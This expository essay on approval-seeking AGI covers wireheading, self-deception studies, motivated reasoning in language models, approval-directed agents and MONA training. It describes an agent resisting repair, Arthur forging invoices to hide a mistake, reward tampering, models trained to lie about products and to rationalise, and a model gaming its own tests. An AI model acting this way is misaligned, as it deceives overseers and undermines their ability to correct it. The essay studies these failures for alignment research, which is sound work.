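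The reward-seeking agent only needs to replace its reward, a single number, so it can still see the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau also consider a setting in which the world can alter the agent's code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent acts exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, because it has already set its reward to the maximum and only a change to its code could lower it. An approval-seeking AGI in this position would have a reason to stop people from repairing it.

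The reward-seeking agent responds to a number regardless of its source, but approval reward depends on the agent's belief about whether others approve. If Nadia writes herself a fan letter, she knows who wrote it, so the letter shouldn't raise her estimate of anyone's approval. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard favours computing an agent's utility from its model of the world for a similar reason, and adds that the model must be accurate.

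The delusion box alone is therefore not enough to show that wanting approval corrupts the estimate. The argument must also show that reward can distort the model itself, which might happen through biased attention and interpretation even when the agent's observations haven't been falsified. The main objection is that an agent that predicts well would expect its mistakes about people to be discovered, and would correct them.

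### Self-deception as a means of persuasion

A false belief might last longer if it brought benefits. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that conscious liars give themselves away through signs such as nervousness. Someone who believes her own story shows no such signs, and she also avoids the mental effort of keeping the truth and the lie apart.

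If Nadia wrongly believes that everyone likes her, she may walk into a meeting relaxed and confident, and people may like her more as a result. Her inflated Â would then raise A. Other people's reactions might partly confirm her mistake instead of correcting it.

*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) tested Trivers's theory with 288 participants in Munich. Everyone took an intelligence test. The experimenters then told half of them that they could earn €15 by persuading other participants, acting as employers, that they had done well. Before these meetings, all the participants privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of a random group of four. Reporting their true belief gave them a better chance of winning a small prize.

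Two of every four people are in the top two, so accurate estimates would average 50%. The participants who expected to persuade someone averaged 62.0%, and the others averaged 57.8%. The difference of 4.2 percentage points was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out one unusually pessimistic participant. In a second experiment with 400 people, the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%, which makes the result more convincing. In both experiments, participants who had nobody to persuade were also overconfident, so expecting to persuade someone can't be the only cause.

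The researchers also tested whether confidence makes people more persuasive. Each would-be persuader saw a ball that hinted at their result but was wrong a quarter of the time, so luck made some people more confident than others with the same result. They then met each employer for a few seconds and said in one sentence how likely they were to be in the top two. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimates by about 0.32 points. About half of this effect came through the number people stated. In some sessions the employers first took a short course in spotting lies, but a problem with the random feedback made those results hard to interpret.

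*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) also found that people overestimated their test results when they expected to persuade others. When these people could look for information about their results, they searched in ways that favoured good news. This resembles Nadia's habit of visiting the colleagues who like her buns.

Something similar happens with beliefs that aren't about oneself. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied debating competitions that assigned speakers to a side at random. After 15 minutes of preparation, before the debates began, the speakers' beliefs about relevant facts had moved towards their assigned side. The gap between the two sides was about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the data and found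 a gap of about 6 points after adjusting for the speakers' earlier beliefs. The shift was clear among speakers who argued for a motion but not among those who argued against it.

These experiments show that having a reason to persuade others can shift people's private beliefs by a few points. They don't show that people misjudge what others think of them, because the beliefs concerned test results and public questions. It is also unclear whether the shift is self-deception, a question Zhang and Rand (2024) raise directly in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*. A debater who spends 15 minutes collecting arguments for one side has more reasons to believe it by the end, so she might change her mind without deceiving herself.

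### Whether self-deception needs its own instinct

Byrnes agrees that people's self-image leans heavily towards what others admire, but he rejects the idea of a specific instinct for self-deception as neuroscientifically implausible. His wider theory suggests that such an instinct would face the grounding problem, because it would have to pick out learned beliefs that are both false and useful for fooling others.

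He also used to think that people simply talk themselves into having admirable qualities, but he now thinks the bias comes from how they think about themselves. When Nadia pictures herself, she tends to picture how she looks to someone else, so the picture feels good if her friends would admire it. Suppose she likes both reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she will come to see walking as what she really wants and reading as a bad habit, and the reverse if they admire readers.

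Byrnes's explanation is as conjectural as the rest of his theory, and the experiments on persuasion don't show whether his or Trivers's is right. The difference matters for an AGI because programmers could leave out a separate instinct for self-deception, but if the bias comes from approval reward itself, they would build it in along with the drive.

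## The case that predictive learning keeps the estimate honest

Byrnes argues in *Valence & Beliefs* (2023) that brains resist wishful thinking fairly well because predictive learning corrects a belief whether or not its owner likes the result. His example is that nobody spends all day opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding it full.

Beliefs about approval should work the same way. Suppose Nadia believes that Owen loves her buns. She will expect him to come over when he sees the box, take a second bun and ask when she is next baking. If he instead leaves half a bun on his plate every week, her predictions will keep being wrong, and each error will push her belief towards the truth, however pleasant the belief is.

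Scott Alexander's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* explains why a brain would keep predictive learning separate from reward learning. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so if reward trained the visual cortex, it would learn not to recognise lions, and a lion would eat you. Alexander therefore argues that reward improves the parts of the brain that choose actions but would make the parts that perceive worse.

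On this view, greater intelligence helps keep the estimate accurate. A more capable agent makes more predictions about people, so a false belief has more chances to be contradicted, though the agent may also find more ways to flatter itself. It would probably also recognise that accurate beliefs are useful. Byrnes expects a sufficiently smart AGI to develop habits that guard against motivated reasoning, as careful people do. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he writes that false beliefs are unlikely to last very long in a smart AGI.

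### The expectation argument

There is also a mathematical reason why searching for flattering evidence should fail. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a probability of 0.5 that Owen approves of her buns, and let Â stand for this probability. She knows that he would smile with probability 0.8 if he approved, and with probability 0.4 if he didn't. Before she looks at his face, she can work out the chance of a smile:

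P(smile) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives her new estimate in each case:

Â after a smile = (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6 = 2/3

Â after no smile = (0.5 × 0.2) / 0.4 = 1/4

She can then average the two results, weighting each by its probability:

0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

The average is the estimate she started with. A smile would raise it and a blank face would lower it, but she can't expect looking to raise it. The same holds for anything else she might observe. If e stands for each possible result of an observation, then

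Σ P(e) × P(approves | e) = Σ P(approves and e) = P(approves)

Nadia can't get round this by stopping when she is pleased. Suppose she looks once, stops if Owen smiles, and looks a second time if he doesn't. If his two reactions are independent once his opinion is given, there are three possible outcomes:

| What she sees | Probability | Final Â |
|---|---|---|
| A smile | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| No smile, then a smile | 0.2 | 0.4 |
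| No smile twice | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The average is 0.4 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.5 again. The smile at the second attempt doesn't bring her back to 0.5, because she remembers the first attempt.

Tricks fail for the same reason. A correct Bayesian always takes into account how she got her evidence. If Nadia tells Owen a joke that would make him smile whether or not he likes her buns, she should learn nothing about the buns from his smile. If she asks only her admirers in the accounts department, she should learn very little about Owen from their praise.

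### When it pays not to look

The expectation argument is about Nadia's average estimate, but approval reward gives her a reason to care about her average reward. Her average estimate determines her average reward only if reward rises in direct proportion to the estimate. Suppose instead that she receives a reward of 1 whenever Â is at least 0.5, and nothing otherwise. If she doesn't look, Â stays at 0.5 and she gets 1. If she looks, she has a 0.6 chance of getting 1, so her expected reward is 0.6. She does better by not looking, even though she updates perfectly.

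Other rules give other results:

| Rule for the reward | Not looking | Looking |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to Â | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 if Â is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 1 if Â is at least 0.6, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2Â − 1, with negative values doubled | 0 | −0.2 |

Under the third rule, Nadia is curious, because only a smile can put her over the threshold. The last rule gives pleasure for approval and pain for disapproval, and counts the pain double. A smile would then bring a reward of 1/3 and a blank face a punishment of 1, so looking lowers her reward by 0.2 on average. In general, an agent avoids information when bad news would lower its reward more than equally large good news would raise it, and seeks information when the reverse is true.

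Nobody knows which rule best describes people. In the simplified version of Byrnes's circuit, reward is proportional to the other person's feeling only while friendliness and arousal stay fixed. A blank face might also make Nadia see Owen as less of a friend or raise the stakes of the conversation, and either change would break that proportionality.

The argument also concerns what Nadia expects, and her expectations may be wrong. Suppose only a fifth of her colleagues really approve of her buns, but she starts at 0.5 for each of them. They will smile 48% of the time, not 60%, and her estimate after looking will average

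0.48 × 2/3 + 0.52 × 1/4 = 0.45

She didn't foresee this drop, but she can learn from it in two ways. Predictive learning will teach her that smiles are rarer than she thought, which lowers her starting estimate towards the truth. Reward will teach her that looking at faces tends to be disappointing. If she learns the second lesson first, she will stop looking, and her starting estimate will stay too high.

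But information usually has practical uses. Suppose Nadia could bring fruit next week instead of buns, and thinks Owen is also 50% likely to approve of that. If she doesn't look at his face today, her chance of pleasing him next week is 0.5 whichever she brings. If she looks, she can bring buns again after a smile and switch to fruit after a blank face, which raises the chance to 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6. An agent that wants approval next week as well as today therefore has a reason to find out the truth. Under the threshold rule, she has to weigh this benefit against what she could lose today by looking.

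### Choosing the data

The largest gap in the protection, which Byrnes describes, is that predictive learning fits the world model to whatever data arrive, and Nadia's desires influence where she goes, what she reads and what she pays attention to. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to believe that socialists tend to be violent. He couldn't simply decide to believe it, but he could search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about what he was doing. Predictive learning would then lead him to sincerely believe it.

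A correct Bayesian would take the search terms into account. Byrnes's example works because the person avoids thinking about them, and reward can teach this avoidance. People learn from experience that taking a good argument seriously may lead them to doubt a belief they like. The prospect of doubt is unpleasant, so they find the argument unappealing before they have read it.

Desire also affects which explanations people think of. Byrnes suggests that when someone wants to open a coconut, the appeal of the open coconut keeps them searching for a method. An engineer imagining how her own design might fail finds each possibility unpleasant, so she is likely to stop early. Similarly, Nadia may quickly think of five ways Owen could have been too busy to finish his bun, without considering that he disliked it. Even if she assesses each explanation fairly, she may still be wrong because she missed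 the right one.

Alexander sees the same difficulty when you notice a yellowish blob out of the corner of your eye and have to decide whether to look. Turning your head is an action, so reward can discourage it, but turning also determines what you will know. Most people would check for a lion, but people who suspect they are behind on their taxes often dread opening the program that would tell them. Alexander speculates that reward may partly train the brain areas that handle unfamiliar matters such as taxes. People could convince themselves that they had paid if reward trained these areas completely, but even 5% could be enough to teach them not to check.

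In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, one reader describes walking through a kitchen that might contain brownies. He wanted to avoid temptation but didn't want to miss the chance of a brownie, so he made a split-second choice to glance at the edge of the counter and not at the part where brownies were most likely to be. Nadia could similarly glance at Owen just after he has thanked her and look away before he takes a bite.

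How much damage this does depends on the consequences of being wrong. Byrnes points out that people rarely fool themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they will get wet if they are mistaken. They fool themselves much more about politics, where a false belief seldom has immediate consequences for the person who holds it. Beliefs about approval could be of either kind. If Nadia wrongly believes that Owen likes her and asks him for a favour, she finds out quickly when he refuses. If she only wants to feel liked, she may never test the belief.

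Byrnes doubts that programmers could remove this weakness from an AGI without making it much less capable. If an AGI can use its full intelligence and motivation to direct its own thinking and choose what to learn, its desires will have some influence on its beliefs. If it can't, he finds it hard to believe that it could do innovative science at a human level. A reply in the comments on his essay offers a low-confidence guess that it wouldn't work to write code that separates planning, where desire should guide thought, from working out what is true. The reply suggests that learned habits of self-criticism are good enough, though not perfect.

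Byrnes's confidence in a smart AGI therefore depends on the AGI learning those habits, which people learn partly because they want to be accurate. He recommends making it less unpleasant to be wrong and taking pride in looking for one's own mistakes. An AGI with approval reward might develop that pride if the people it admired valued accuracy, but approval reward would discourage it from looking for its mistakes if they preferred agreement.

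### Opinions that never come out

Even an agent that looks at everything can learn only from differences that it can observe. Suppose Owen is so polite that he smiles with probability 0.8 whether or not he approves. Nadia's estimate after one smile is then

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5

Her estimate of his opinion will still be 0.5 after a hundred smiles. Her predictions of his smiles can be perfectly calibrated while she knows nothing about what he thinks. If she had started at 0.9 because she liked the idea, her estimate would still be 0.9.

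Nadia can't look inside Owen's mind the way she can open a wallet to check what is in it. A better world model would help if his behaviour showed what he thought, for instance if he never finished a bun. But when two theories of a person predict the same behaviour, prediction error can't favour one over the other. An agent could then settle on the more flattering theory without becoming less accurate.

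### A false belief, or cross-talk

People often act as though others share their enthusiasms. This is a useful case for the second position because Byrnes has changed his mind about its cause. In 2025 he attributed it to the typical mind fallacy, the assumption that other people's minds are like one's own. If losing a game makes someone sad, his brain connects losing with sadness, and when he sees another player lose, it connects that player with sadness too. This is how Byrnes explains why the boy begged an adult to watch his video game.

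On that account, predictive learning should gradually remove the mistake. Byrnes observes that it becomes rarer between the ages of 4 and 16 as children develop better models of other people. He thinks it lasts longer in people who have little natural interest in watching others, people whose own tastes are unusual, and people whose companions are too polite to show boredom. But it can persist even in someone who knows better. Byrnes admits that he seems to feel that readers get as excited as he does by every detail of his technical essays, though he knows they probably don't.

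In his 2026 notes he therefore leans towards a different explanation, that the effect depends on "cross-talk" between thoughts rather than on a false belief. Nadia may know that Owen finds trains dull. But when she tells him about a new timetable, her own delight in trains is active at the same time as her thought of Owen, and her brain may respond as if the delight were his.

Prediction error would correct a false belief but might not correct cross-talk. Nadia's world model already predicts Owen's boredom correctly, so it has no error to learn from. The signal used to compute her reward comes from a separate predictor, which in Byrnes's theory learns only while she attends to her own body, so Owen's real feelings never correct it. Her belief about his opinion could therefore be accurate while her reward depended on something else. Byrnes thinks cross-talk is more likely than a false belief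 to persist in a very intelligent and knowledgeable agent, but he doesn't give the details and says he is still quite uncertain.

Byrnes also hopes to make use of cross-talk. An AGI that innately enjoyed clearing up confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly and take pride in doing the same. It might then tell people the truth even when they didn't enjoy hearing it. Byrnes prefers this route to having the AGI seek a particular person's approval, because he thinks that coming across as honest is easier to learn than honesty. How the AGI comes across affects what the other person does next, so a predictive learner picks it up naturally. An accurate estimate of approval would make an approval-seeking AGI better at pleasing people without making it more honest.

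### When reward also shapes the world model

The argument so far assumes that prediction error alone trains the world model, but designers can train it in other ways. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero learns a model of a game and uses it to plan. Its training only requires the model to predict rewards, how well a position will turn out, and which moves are worth considering. The model doesn't have to predict what the board or screen will look like. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if planning with it gives the same values as planning with the real environment, even if it leaves out other details.

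An agent gains nothing if its value-equivalent model of a board game is too optimistic, because the rules determine who wins and training would correct a false prediction of a win. However, a value-equivalent model can discard any distinction that doesn't affect reward. If an agent were rewarded for every smile a camera detected, sincere and polite smiles would bring the same reward, so its model would not have to distinguish them.

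Approval reward makes this worse because the agent computes the reward from its own estimate. Suppose the model sets Â to 1 for everyone and predicts a reward of 1 at every meeting. The reward function takes Â as input and returns 1, so the prediction is correct. If training checks only reward predictions, there is no error to correct, even if everyone in the office dislikes the agent. A model that also had to predict what people do would still mispredict the half-eaten buns.

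The brain-like AGI Byrnes describes would learn its world model from prediction error, so this gap isn't a flaw in his proposal. But his optimism about beliefs depends heavily on that choice. If programmers also let reward adjust the world model, perhaps to make the agent more efficient, they could create an agent like Alexander's visual cortex that can't see lions.

### What reward training does to language models

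Language models offer some evidence on this question because a single network both represents the world and produces the answers. Developers first train the network to predict text, then adjust it with rewards, often based on people's ratings of its replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This second stage could change what the network represents, or only the answers it produces.

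*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant whose training rewarded user satisfaction. A user asked for a product with a certain feature, and the assistant had data showing that the cheapest product had the feature, data showing that it lacked the feature, or no information either way. When the data showed that the feature was absent, Llama-3-8b claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before the training and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When there was no information, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

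To find out whether the model had come to believe its own claims, the researchers asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then measured how far its claims depended on those beliefs:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and its claim that it is. The index is near 0 when the claims follow the beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated. The training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

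This supports the second position, but multiple-choice answers are a weak measure of belief because they are also outputs of the trained model. The RLHF comparisons also used only two small models. Other researchers use a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the network's internal activity. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) reports that a probe fitted before reward training could still read the relevant distinction afterwards, even in models that had come to give the same verdict every time.

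*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that started from the same weights but had different later training. The newer version agreed with users' mistaken opinions about a tenth as often, but the share of internal components used both for this agreement and for lying barely changed. In another pair of models, later training made this kind of agreement 3.6 times as strong, while the internal measure only went from 0.846 to 0.848. Training seems to have changed the strength of the behaviour without substantially changing the components that produce it.

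*Honesty Is a Race*, however, cites a finding by Nabi (2026) that one common method of reward training preserves the information in a network but changes the direction that encodes it. A probe trained afterwards can still read the information, but one trained before may not. This would matter for an AGI whose reward function relied on a fixed reading of the concept "she is pleased with me". The world model could still represent Owen's opinion correctly while the reward function read the wrong thing.

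Some evidence weighs against this case. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason in writing before it answered. In one of five settings, they rewarded it for recommending a smaller payment now over a larger one later, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model followed the principles less often and increasingly twisted them to justify the choice it had learned. In one case it played down the larger payment, reasoning that "I may not even need it in a year". The written reasoning also misled a small model that was checking the answers.

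Howe and Carroll distinguish whether a model "says what it thinks" from whether it "thinks what it wants to think". A model could faithfully report reasoning that leaned towards a conclusion it had learned to favour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already seen this kind of reasoning in models they trained on user feedback, and speculated that a model might be "internalizing" the justifications it gave to trick users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

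The written reasoning can't show whether that happened. In their main experiment, Howe and Carroll instructed the model to state the answer it believed correct before working through the principles, which makes rationalisation more likely. When they asked it to apply the principles strictly, the trend was less smooth. They also ran each experiment only once, on one model. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded the reasoning, though its scores on a five-point scale were within one point of a human's on 46 of 50 examples.

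*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) found that probes of a model's internal states could detect motivated reasoning, even before the model wrote any reasoning. In the experiments, a hint in the question pushed the model towards an answer, which it then justified without mentioning the hint. Probes applied after the model had finished reasoning did better than a monitor that read only the text. The model's internal states therefore carried a trace of the real cause that its written reasoning left out. But these models were responding to hints, not to reward training, and a trace that a probe can read may not affect what the model concludes.

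These studies suggest that reward training changes what language models say more than what they represent. They don't test approval reward directly, because none of them measured a model's estimate of whether a person approved of it. In most of them, the reward also depended only on the model's output, so a model could earn it by changing its answers without changing its internal representations. An agent with approval reward instead gets its reward from its internal representations.

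*Honesty Is a Race* describes the closest test, a 2026 study in which a probe's score helped train the model the probe was reading. A probe fitted beforehand stayed largely reliable as long as the training algorithm couldn't trace the score back through the probe and adjust the network directly to raise it. Byrnes's separation of reward from predictive learning imposes a similar restriction, and the designer has to work out how to build it.

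## The case for judging plans by the overseer's predicted rating

Predictive learning may give an agent an accurate picture of what people think, but it doesn't determine how the agent uses that picture. If Nadia knows that her boss never checks the petty cash, she can use that knowledge to hide a mistake. The third position is therefore about how the agent chooses between plans.

Christiano set out this position in 2014. In his text on Arbital, a human called Hugh oversees an AI agent called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed. It is easy to confuse with an agent that acts to cause high ratings later:

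Approval-directed: choose the action a with the highest E[rating Hugh would give a after long thought]

Rating-seeking: choose the action a with the highest E[ratings Hugh will give once a has happened]

E is the expected value. Suppose Arthur has accidentally deleted some invoices, and Hugh will rate its work on Friday from 0 to 1. If Arthur reports the loss, Hugh will be annoyed and give 0.6. If Arthur forges new invoices, there is a 90% chance that Hugh notices nothing and gives 0.9, and a 10% chance that he finds out and gives 0.

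| Action | Expected rating on Friday | Rating Hugh would give the plan today |
|---|---|---|
| Report the loss | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Forge the invoices | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.05 |

The rating-seeking agent forges the invoices, while the approval-directed agent reports the loss because Hugh would hate the plan to forge them if he heard about it today. This agent doesn't consider how likely he is to find out.

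Hugh doesn't have to rate anything, since Arthur only predicts the rating he would give. The imagined Hugh can therefore have hours to think, powerful computers and a staff of assistants. He can also judge very small steps, such as which lines of play a chess program explores, not just its final move. Christiano needs these additions because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh. Without them, Arthur could play chess no better than Hugh can judge it.

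The result also depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and thinks Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Christiano recommends rating dangerous mistakes very low and penalizing excess caution only slightly. If Hugh would give −1,000 for driving onto a collapsing bridge, the expected rating for crossing falls to 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. Arthur then takes the detour if Hugh would deduct only 0.1 for it when the bridge is sound.

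### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, compares Christiano's proposal with an older solution to a simpler problem. An agent that tries to maximise its predicted future reward has an incentive to tamper with whatever computes the reward. Demski calls this the easy problem of wireheading. The solution is for the agent to score every plan, including any plan to change its reward function, with the reward function it has now.

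Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this "current-RF optimization", where RF stands for reward function. They trace it to several earlier works, including one by Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Their running example is a grid where an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. Suppose the grid has one diamond and three rocks, and the agent could rewrite its reward function so that rocks also count as +1:

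| Plan | Score from the function in place afterwards | Score from the current function |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the function and deliver everything | 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 |

An agent that maximises its future reward rewrites its reward function, but an agent that judges plans by its current one doesn't, because the rewrite would lead to a goal area full of rocks, which the current function rates as bad.

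In the hard problem, the reward depends on a person's judgement, so the agent can raise its score without changing its code by deceiving or brainwashing that person. The current reward function no longer prevents this if it only tells the agent to get high ratings from Hugh, since a brainwashed Hugh would give them. Approval-direction applies the earlier solution to the person by judging each plan by how Hugh, as he is now, would rate it. He would give a plan to brainwash him a terrible rating.

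The delusion box is a separate problem, which Everitt and colleagues treat as tampering with the reward function's inputs. Neither solution deals with it automatically. Hugh would presumably dislike a plan to cover a camera with a picture, but only if the agent's model presents the plan to him in those terms.

### Alex and Hugh

Byrnes thinks people already do something like this. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* describes Alex, who greatly admires an honest person called Hugh and would love to have his approval. Alex may be certain that he could win it later by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But while considering the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan feels bad and he tends to drop it.

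Approval reward responds to thoughts, so when Alex imagines that the person whose approval he wants would disapprove of how he plans to get it, that counts against the plan before he has done anything.

Byrnes adds that Alex might deceive Hugh anyway if other considerations outweighed this one. One such consideration, on Byrnes's own theory, is that Alex can also enjoy picturing Hugh congratulating him next week. Which feeling is stronger may depend on whether Alex pictures Hugh hearing about the plan or Hugh after it has worked. Alex could also describe the plan to himself more kindly, perhaps as sparing Hugh needless worry, and then the imagined Hugh might not object. The motivated reasoning that distorts Nadia's view of Owen could distort this judgement too.

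A reader objected that people working on difficult questions in philosophy or long-term strategy seem to want approval mainly from actual people, not imagined ones. Byrnes replied that what people mainly do doesn't matter much to him. If a few people sometimes keep to their self-image when they are sure nobody will find out, or even when those they love will despise them for it, then a brain can work this way and he can study how. This reply is fair for his purpose, but it shows only that the mechanism is possible. It doesn't show how reliable the mechanism would be in an AGI, or whether it works for an imagined judge who never responds. Byrnes writes that he doesn't know whether the mechanism leads to a safe design.

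### What the stand-in learns

An AGI couldn't wait for Hugh, the human overseer, to judge every plan. Byrnes points out that one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and he expects useful AGI work to need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also be expressed in terms of a world model that people can't read. The agent therefore needs a learned model that predicts Hugh's ratings, and Demski's first worry about approval-directed agents is how anyone could trust that model.

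The stand-in may learn the wrong thing from its training examples. Demski imagines teaching an AI what building a bridge means by labelling examples. The AI could learn the intended concept or "whatever these people labelled as building a bridge". The second always fits the labels at least as well as the first. Extra negative examples can't rule it out, because people label those too.

A predictor trained on Hugh's past ratings has the same ambiguity. It could learn to predict what Hugh would think after long reflection or the number Hugh enters. These differ only where Hugh made a mistake, and in those cases predicting the number he entered fits the data better. Demski suggests asking people to judge hypothetical cases, including worlds where nobody is evaluating anything. But people would then have to understand the AI's explanations of its own concepts, which is another unsolved problem.

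### Choosing the luckiest error

Even random errors matter once an agent searches for the highest prediction. Suppose Arthur has 1,000 possible actions, all equally good, and each predicted rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Arthur takes the action with the highest prediction. Since the actions are equally good, this is simply the one with the luckiest error:

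| Number of actions | How much better the winner looks than it is, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

The mistake does no harm here, because any other action would have been just as good. Now suppose the true ratings also vary, with a standard deviation of 1. The predictions then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the best of 1,000 has a predicted rating about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 points above average. Half of that advantage is real, so Hugh gets an action 2.3 points better than a typical one, even though it falls short of its prediction by the same amount.

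Arthur could allow for this by halving each prediction's distance from the average, which would make its expectations accurate without changing its choice. A correctly calculated expected rating already includes such a correction. The correction matters most when some predictions are less reliable than others. If a strange plan looks 6 points above average, but the errors for such plans have a standard deviation of 3, Arthur should expect it to be only 6 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.6 points above average. If a familiar plan looks 3 points above average and the standard deviation is 1, Arthur should expect 1.5 points and choose that plan. To make this correction, Arthur has to know where its model of Hugh is unreliable. Christiano suggests that Arthur should sometimes consult the real Hugh when the stakes are high, even if it already knows the answer.

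Rare, large errors are more dangerous because they make the outcome worse the longer Arthur thinks. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would horrify Hugh but gets the highest possible predicted rating, because nothing like it appeared in the training data. If Arthur considers 10 plans, it has a 1% chance of finding at least one such plan. If it considers 1,000, the chance is 63%, and if it considers 10,000, it is almost certain to find one.

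### Turner's objection

This calculation treats the plans as random draws. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects that an agent's training also influences which plans it thinks of. He compares an agent that wants diamonds with one that wants a high score from a program that grades plans for getting diamonds. Past rewards will have taught the first agent about diamonds and the second about the grader, so the second will readily come up with plans such as studying how the grader works. The first agent might stumble on a plan that fools its own judgement, but nothing has trained it to look for one. Turner thinks an approval-directed agent resembles the second, with predicted approval as the score.

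Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied to Turner that the diamond-seeking agent also chooses plans using a fallible model, its own prediction of how many diamonds it will get. A grader that considers the whole plan could give a low score to any plan that would trick it. Shah therefore thinks the dispute depends on how often a grader would miss a trick, which the argument about motives can't settle.

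Christiano offers two further defences. The first is to make Arthur's thinking approval-directed too. Arthur would then perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of that step, and Hugh wouldn't approve of Arthur searching for flaws in his judgement. But Christiano isn't sure anyone can build an intelligent agent without goal-directed processes inside it, and he calls this probably the most important question to follow up.

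His other defence is that approval-directed agents "fail gracefully". If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would work half-heartedly, and Hugh would soon notice. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem from him. Arbital's *Act based agents* extends the argument to any agent that follows its user's short-term preferences. Even a very crude model of people is enough to predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed. An agent with a roughly correct model would ask what to do and avoid manipulating anyone, so people would have time to correct its other mistakes.

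This defence is convincing for errors that affect all ratings about equally, such as Hugh's apathy. It is less convincing for a rare plan with a wildly inflated rating, because the agent will choose that plan even if the rest of the model is excellent. The defence therefore depends on how hard the agent searches and how unusual the plans it considers are. Christiano also acknowledges particular problems for an agent that learns approval from examples. For instance, someone other than Hugh might enter false ratings, and the agent might act on them as soon as it expected them to appear.

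### Plans the overseer can't follow

Demski's other worry is that agents that plan ahead may outperform approval-directed ones. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that is trying to invent new nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The real Hugh could wait to see whether the experiment worked, but the stand-in has to rate the idea in advance, which it can't do if it knows only what Hugh knows and Hugh has never heard of these resonances.

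*Act based agents* calls this limited foresight a fundamental drawback, but also part of why such agents are robust. It argues that users don't have to be as clever as the AI. It may be enough for a person to be able to evaluate, over a few days, a decision that the AI makes in seconds. Users could also get help from other AI systems of the same kind, so that their ability to judge grows with the AI's ability to act. Byrnes doubts that Christiano's methods for this would work well and wants to keep approval-direction without them.

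One comment on Byrnes's essay proposes rewarding the AI when the simulated human understands its explanations. The simulated human would reject a plan involving plasma flux resonances if the AI couldn't explain them in simpler terms. This would exclude some nonsense, but it would also reward the AI for explanations that are convincing even when they are inaccurate.

### Training on short-sighted approval

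Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a training method based on a similar idea. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows from it, whereas MONA stops after the present step and adds the overseer's opinion:

Ordinary training: credit for an action = its reward + expected later rewards

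MONA: credit for an action = its reward + the overseer's approval of it

The overseer approves each action based on how useful it seems for the future, without seeing what it leads to. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets undeserved reward by combining two or more steps, none of which would be enough alone. Unlike Christiano's Arthur, the agent doesn't have to consult a model of the overseer before it acts, because the approval comes from outside the agent during training.

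Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by bad code that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests. The setting was rather artificial, because the researchers had first told the model to write incorrect solutions as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement.

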